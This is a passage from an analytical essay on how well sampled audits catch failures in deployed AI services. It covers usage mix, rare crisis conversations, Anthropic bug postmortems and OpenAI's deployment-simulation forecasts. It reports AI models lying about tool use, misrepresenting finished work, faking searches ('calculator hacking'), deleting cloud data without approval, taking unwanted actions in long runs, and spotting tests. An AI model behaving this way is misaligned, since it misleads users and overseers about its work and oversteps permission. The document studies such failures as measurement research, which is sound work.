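Few users could catch the defects that checks miss by reading all the output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

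The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not its only cause. An auditor who drew a new sample only when a new model came out could have missed both the rise and the decline.

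### A changing mix of tasks

Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the sampled conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about 720 from those ten tasks and at most 2,280 from all the others, or less than one per remaining task on average. Even if the remaining tasks were all equally common, about 1,400 of them would not appear in the sample, and more would be missing if some were rarer than others.

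Published usage data can also omit the rarest tasks. For its study of agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from its API and grouped similar ones. To protect privacy, its system then dropped every group with too few calls or too few customers. The results may therefore omit a task that only two or three customers perform, even though its calls were as likely to be sampled as any others.

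An estimated 0.8% of tool calls in the API data were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a sample of 3,000 calls would contain about 24 of them. If all 24 had no faults, up to 12% of irreversible calls could still be faulty. Anthropic also cannot reliably link the separate requests that make up one run of an agent, so nobody could convert that figure into a rate per run.

The mix also changes over time. In the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from one week in February with its sample from the previous November. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and coursework from 19% to 12%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coursework fell partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Casual users were also joining, and programmers were moving work from Claude.ai to the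 API.

Changes of this size in broad categories have a modest effect on the overall failure rate. Moving 7% of traffic from one category to another changes that rate by 7% of the difference between the two categories' failure rates, or 0.07 percentage points if one fails 1% of the time and the other 2%. Almost every task in the February sample had also appeared in an earlier sample, so an auditor with results for each task could correct for most of the change by reweighting the tasks.

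Narrower uses can grow much faster. On the API, automated sales outreach at least doubled its share of traffic in the same three months, and so did automated trading and market monitoring. An audit from November would have given those uses at most half the weight they had by February.

The mix of users also affects the success rate. By Claude's assessment, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points when Anthropic compared users with similar tasks, models, countries and purposes. If this gap held and newer users' share of conversations rose by 20 points, the overall success rate would fall by about 0.8 points with no change in the model or the tasks. Anthropic cautions that the gap may exist partly because its data leaves out early users who gave up on Claude.

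All of these comparisons relied on samples covering a single week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations continuously. In the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That difference is about twice the change between November and February. Even a valid sample of 3,000 outputs from one Tuesday's log would therefore represent the month poorly.

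Some tasks are much more common on certain dates. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. If tax makes up 0.2% of conversations on a normal day, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 6 tax conversations in May and 48 on 14 April. Even if the audit found no failures among them, the failure rate for tax could still be as high as 39% based on the May sample, or 6% based on the April sample. The May audit would therefore be less informative about tax answers on 14 April, when the most people depend on them.

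### Rare conversations that matter a great deal

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often messages to ChatGPT show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last two columns of the table apply those estimates to a random sample of 3,000 messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected in 3,000 messages | Chance of none in the sample |
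|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 | 22% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.9 | 41% |

The categories overlap, and the two shares for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

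The bad replies an audit looks for are rarer than the messages that prompt them. If ChatGPT mishandled one in ten of the messages that show suicidal thoughts or plans, the bad replies would be 0.005% of all replies. An auditor would need about 60,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing one. Sampling users instead of messages would help, since 3,000 users would include four or five with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but reviewers would then have to read a week of conversations for each user.

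Operators therefore search the traffic with automated classifiers, which also make errors. OpenAI warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures substantially. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Estimates of how many messages indicate psychosis or mania are sensitive to small errors in the classifier's assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If 1,000 of 10 million messages are real cases, it flags 900 of them and about 10,000 others. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them and recover the true share of 0.01%. But if the false-alarm rate is 0.11% and the analyst assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.02%, about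 twice the true share. A reliable estimate requires knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, which takes a very large labelled sample.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, which gives it many more relevant cases. According to an addendum to the system card (the safety documentation) for its GPT-5 model, OpenAI built the newer tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for comparing two models but are a weaker guide to how much a new model will improve the service.

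On the mental-health test, the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new one, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% for challenging mental-health conversations in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in real traffic. For self-harm and suicide, the two figures were closer, at 61% on the test and 65% in real traffic, although the real-traffic figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

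Expert reviewers don't settle every case either. Clinicians who graded the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. An auditor who finds one doubtful reply in 60,000 may therefore not know whether to count one failure or none.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happens.

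Whether an audit would find such failures depends on whether it samples conversations or replies. If one conversation in 1,000 has 200 replies and all the others have five, a sample of 3,000 conversations would include about three long ones. A sample of 3,000 replies would include about 115 from long conversations, because long conversations contain nearly 4% of all replies. If the safeguards weakened only in the last 50 replies of each long conversation, about 29 of the 115 would come from that part.

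Sampling individual replies gives much better coverage of long conversations, but it makes each review harder. A reply can look harmless until the reviewer knows what the user wrote 100 messages earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that some risks become clear only when several separate conversations are considered together. To find those risks, a reviewer would need to see the user's recent history, so the natural unit to sample would be the user.

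OpenAI reports progress on both problems. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected because failure was likely. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. All these results come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary long conversations.

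### Three bugs at once, August and September 2025

Accounts of defects are a different kind of evidence from usage statistics. A company usually investigates after users complain or staff notice damage, and it chooses what to publish. Its account can show that a kind of defect occurs in a real service and how it got past the checks. It can't show how often audits miss defects, because there is no comparable record of the defects that were caught before release or never noticed. A company that publishes two accounts in a year may have missed two defects out of three, or two out of three hundred. Outsiders can also confirm the complaints more easily than the causes.

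In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's service began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, and they gave worse answers to shorter requests. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

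On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. It occasionally caused models to give a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. A user who wrote in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. The fault affected three models, and the last of them was affected until 2 September.

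At about the same time, engineers released a rewrite of the code that selects each token. In December 2024, they had noticed that the code sometimes dropped the most probable token because different steps calculated probabilities at different levels of precision, and they had added a workaround. The rewrite fixed the precision problem, so they removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method now sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

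On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. During the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked on the 29th, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Engineers deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished extending it to every platform on 18 September.

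Misrouting varied widely by platform. The right-hand column shows how many misrouted requests a random sample of 3,000 Sonnet 4 requests would have contained.

| Traffic | Share misrouted | Expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August | 0.8% | 24 |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 16% | 480 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 5 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | below 0.0004% | below 0.012 |

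On Vertex AI, an auditor would have needed to sample at least 750,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including one misrouted request. A clean audit of Claude on that platform would have been correct, but the auditor could not have used it to judge the service that customers on other platforms were getting.

About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect this many users because each user makes many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error if errors were independent. In fact the errors clustered, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users had a whole session of degraded answers while others noticed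 nothing, and an auditor who sampled whole sessions would have faced a large design effect.

The table suggests that, except on Vertex AI, rarity was not the main obstacle. Even in early August, a sample of 3,000 Sonnet 4 requests would have included about 24 misrouted ones, but recognising them would have been much harder. Suppose reviewers normally judge 5% of answers to be poor, and misrouting doubles this to 10%. A sample of 3,000 would then contain an average of 150 poor answers without the bug and about 151 with it, while chance alone moves the count by about 12 in either direction. Even in the worst hour, the bug would have added only 24 poor answers to a sample of that size. Reviewers who could see which server produced each answer would have been far more likely to notice a pattern.

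Anthropic says its evaluations similarly failed to capture the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Before a change, the company normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it releases the change to a small "canary" group of users first.

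Privacy rules limited what engineers could read, especially when users had not reported a conversation as feedback. The easiest conversations to examine were therefore ones users had complained about, which could help engineers diagnose a fault but not estimate how common it was.

Anthropic does not explain why the canary releases did not reveal the bugs. Releasing to a small group is a good way to catch a change that does obvious harm to everyone, but the harm from these bugs depended on other conditions. The load-balancing change was harmful because of a routing error already in place. The token-selection bug's behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the combined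 reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added tests for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which can catch errors caused by the live configuration, such as a change in routing. The company also promised better tools for investigating user feedback while protecting privacy.

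### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain again. Several told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The models and the API were unaffected. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded on his blog that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

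One of the three was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long delays were making the program seem frozen. In its tests, results were slightly worse and waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic judged this acceptable, but users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. A larger sample would not have helped, because the tests had already measured the loss and the disagreement was about whether it counted as a defect.

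The second problem was a bug that only some sessions could trigger. From 26 March, the program was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it discarded the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it could not have triggered the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took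 more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers have.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed the lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

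A small drop is hard to detect even when the evaluation covers the right tasks. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks with the old instructions and 67% with the new ones. An evaluator would need about 3,800 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 tasks each, the chance would be about 17%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a test set of a few hundred tasks can still easily miss a drop that many thousands of users experience.

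Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they again looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The continuous evaluations that Anthropic had promised the previous September would probably not have helped if they sent prompts directly to the models, because the faults were in how Claude Code handled settings, sessions and instructions. The company now plans to put changes that might reduce quality through broader evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release.

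### A type of task that the tests did not include

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

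The company designed many of its earlier safety controls around individual actions, and it concedes that evaluations intended for shorter tasks may miss what a model does over hours or days. If none of the older models had worked on one problem for days, their logs would contain no such runs, and a larger audit of their outputs would not have helped.

OpenAI then replayed, with the new safeguards, a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI selected these tasks for their known failures, the replay is good evidence about problems the company had already seen, but it does not give a failure rate for long tasks in general. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored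 access. It does not say how many runs that covers, so an outsider cannot use the absence of failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

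## Experiments comparing test samples with later deployment

Researchers can test how well a sample predicts later use by forecasting the rate of each kind of failure before a release and measuring the actual rate afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for models that OpenAI released between November 2025 and March 2026. Their method, *deployment simulation*, applies random sampling to a model that has no users yet.

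### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start with conversations that people had with the model already in use. They pick user messages uniformly at random and delete everything after each one, leaving a *prefix* of the conversation. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure not recorded before. A grading model counts the known kinds, using a fixed prompt for each. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the two rates. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25 cases per 100,000 replies and the rate after release was 39.

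In Deming's terms, the simulation is an enumerative study of how a new model answers old messages. The comparison after release tests the analytic step, which is using those results to predict how the model will answer the messages people send next.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026. For that model, the researchers forecast 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice on self-harm, and nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

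The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how users would adapt to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Traffic outside the study

The main study sampled from a much narrower set of conversations than OpenAI's full traffic. It included only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process.

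The study applied the same filters before and after release, so a forecast that matches production is evidence only about traffic that passed the filters. A business that sends contracts to the model through the API learns little from the match. Users may also choose Temporary Chats for subjects where failures matter most, though the study has no data on this.

The comparison also uses the same graders before and after release. If they miss half of all cases both times, the forecast will match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

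### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

The researchers compared their forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail and that OpenAI uses in its system cards. A higher failure rate on the set should mean more failures in production. The set covers nine of the harmful-content categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases.

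In 13 of the 27, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). (A forum post of the same title attributes both percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but they pool all three releases.)

The difference comes from five cases where the simulation was right and the Challenging Prompts were wrong. Three of these concern extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as a miss. This is a real weakness of a small, fixed set of prompts, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is worse. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10.

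The Challenging Prompts were slightly more accurate for the 14 smaller changes, with 9 correct directions against 8. Neither score is much better than guessing, but errors about small changes matter less.

### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation also forecasts how often each failure will occur. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

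| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools is the method's best result. The rate tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

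The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at about 12 cases per 700,000 replies when the true number was about 246. It implied a drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

Large errors were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, over all three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

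This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are far more common than others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had hypothesised in advance that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. Their test scores each forecast rate *p* against the *K* cases found among *N* replies:

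$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

Lower scores are better and mean that the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66).

Common failures count most in this average. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools and lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, and without that category the two methods would have been nearly tied. With only 20 categories and such uneven weights, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

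The researchers point out that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most wants to know about. But nobody can identify those 11 categories until after release, and selecting them guarantees that the simple forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. The simple forecast had the smaller error in six of the other nine categories. A developer who sees a large predicted change before release doesn't know whether the category belongs to the group of 11 or the group of nine.

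### Corrections after the results were known

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the April forecasts were blind to the outcome, though not made entirely before deployment.

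The team then found two mistakes in the figures it had registered for the competing forecasts. One was a programming error in the estimates from the Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error: the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The true rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the copying error made the simple forecast look far worse than it was.

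Both corrections worsened the simulation's results. It had beaten the simple forecast in 12 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.20) and the Challenging Prompts in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006), but these counts fell to 11 (*p* = 0.66) and 6 (*p* = 0.047). The researchers say the corrected result against the Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not beat either the simple forecast or the Challenging Prompts at the usual 5% significance level.

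Publishing all three stages makes the study more credible than a single favourable number would, but the advantage over the Challenging Prompts in predicting rates still needs a clean test on another release.

### The simulated environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's.

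Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and *r*(5.4) for its real rate. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right changes only the prefixes. The second keeps the prefixes and the model the same and changes only the environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

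The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the production system, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are harder to fix, because a web search run weeks later may return different results.

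Between December and March, with a new model in the same product, changes in what people asked caused fairly modest forecast errors, which is encouraging for anyone who samples past traffic to learn about future use. But the comparison covers only one change of model in one filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

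### Failure rates under an unchanged model

The researchers also tracked weekly failure rates under GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between models, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

If users caused the variation, an audit from a model's first week could be out of date by its fifth, even with the same model running. But OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so its own changes may have caused some of the variation.

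Chance probably also contributes. The GPT-5.1 data consist of about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week. A failure with a steady rate of 5 per 100,000 would average two or three cases a week, so its measured rate could easily double or halve from one week to the next.

The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period, hoping to even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

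### A detection threshold for unknown failures

The 20 categories cover only failures that someone has already described. Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. This threshold is similar to the zero-failure bound but stricter.

Let θ be the true rate of some new kind of failure. The researchers assumed that their audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, so it can miss one only if nine or fewer cases turn up. They also assumed that there are at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any that exceed the threshold, which allows 0.5% for each kind. The threshold is the θ that solves

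$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}=0.005$$

When *N* is large and θ is small, the sum depends only on *N*θ, the expected number of cases. The solution is *N*θ ≈ 20, so with 700,000 replies, θ is about 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. Ten chances of 0.5% add up to at most 5%, even if the kinds of failure are related.

The rule of three would give a threshold of 3/700,000, or 0.0004%, if the audit needed only one case and had only one kind of failure to look for. Requiring ten cases and allowing for ten kinds of failure makes the threshold almost seven times higher. On a service with 10 million replies a day, a new kind of failure just below the higher threshold would occur about 285 times a day.

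The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic. How much this proves depends on the assumption that ten cases are enough for the audit to recognise a new pattern, and there is little evidence for that. If it needed 100 cases, the same calculation would give *N*θ ≈ 128 and a threshold of 0.018%, more than six times the threshold for ten cases. In retrospect, the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, but that was the most frequent failure in any of the deployments the study forecast, so it was among the easiest to find.

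OpenAI gives a separate limit for known failures and does not expect the simulation to measure any rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. Estimating the rates of rarer failures requires other methods, such as oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

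A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. They sampled these uniformly from the tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, so the sampling frame again omits some traffic. The second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

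To check the result, they showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated run that looks real could still contain more or fewer failures than a real one. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks was therefore the more relevant check, and it gave failure rates close to those in the real runs.

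Researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation. It answered yes for 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but for at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests. If a model responds differently to obvious test questions, those tests would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

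Researchers drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting rates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

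These are good results for conversations that were two to three years old and came from volunteers. A 2.44-fold error may be acceptable to an auditor who needs to know whether a failure occurs once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000, but it is too large for checking whether a new model is 30% worse than the last.

A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extends the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Of the WildChat estimates, 95% were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the estimate is 10 cases per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110.

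The method was weakest for the six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so a few extreme ratios may account for much of it. Their explanation is still plausible: about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and few resemble work with tools.

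Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). There were no production data from the other companies, so neither ranking could be checked against actual use of their models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, rather than the rare, serious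 failures that Petri is meant to provoke.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation before releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 categories, an average of up to two would appear to change even if none had.

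The simulation also contained no calculator hacking. The earlier 21-fold underestimate is a reason to treat this result with some caution, although the environment has improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

The system card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep each forecast's graders and software unchanged until it had checked the forecast, even while building better ones.

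The simulation predicted that, in internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. This forecast received some confirmation when OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model and saw increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the next simulation of this kind, in which the new model worked on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned conduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

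### When only the best-scoring output is used

In all these experiments, the auditor samples the replies that users would receive. Some systems generate many candidates and use only the highest-scoring one. A random sample of all the candidates can then badly misrepresent the chosen ones.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies this in automated design. Testing a new material or a neural network is expensive, so engineers train a cheaper model, called a *surrogate*, to predict the test result. They use the surrogate to score a large pool of candidates and pick the highest. A candidate may come top because the surrogate overrates it.

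Suppose the surrogate seriously overrates a share *p* of all candidates, and that these always receive the highest scores. The winner from a pool of *N* random candidates is then overrated whenever the pool contains at least one of them, which has probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 100, this is 63%. An audit of randomly chosen candidates would correctly find a 1% error rate, but nearly two-thirds of the designs engineers then used would be worse than expected.

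This is the worst case, and the overrated candidates may instead get middling scores and never win. Ma and Zhao tested what happens in practice on three design problems for which they had every candidate's true result. In one, which involved choosing settings for a classifier, two surrogates of the same type, trained by the same recipe, overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly sampled candidates. When the winner was chosen from a pool of 1,000, it was never overrated under one surrogate and always overrated under the other.

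In another problem, ten surrogates of one type all had error rates between 28% and 33% in the uniform audit. As the pools grew, the failure rate among winners rose to nearly 100% for four of them and fell below 1% for five. The uniform audit did not distinguish the good surrogates from the bad ones, and it sometimes made a safe surrogate look dangerous.

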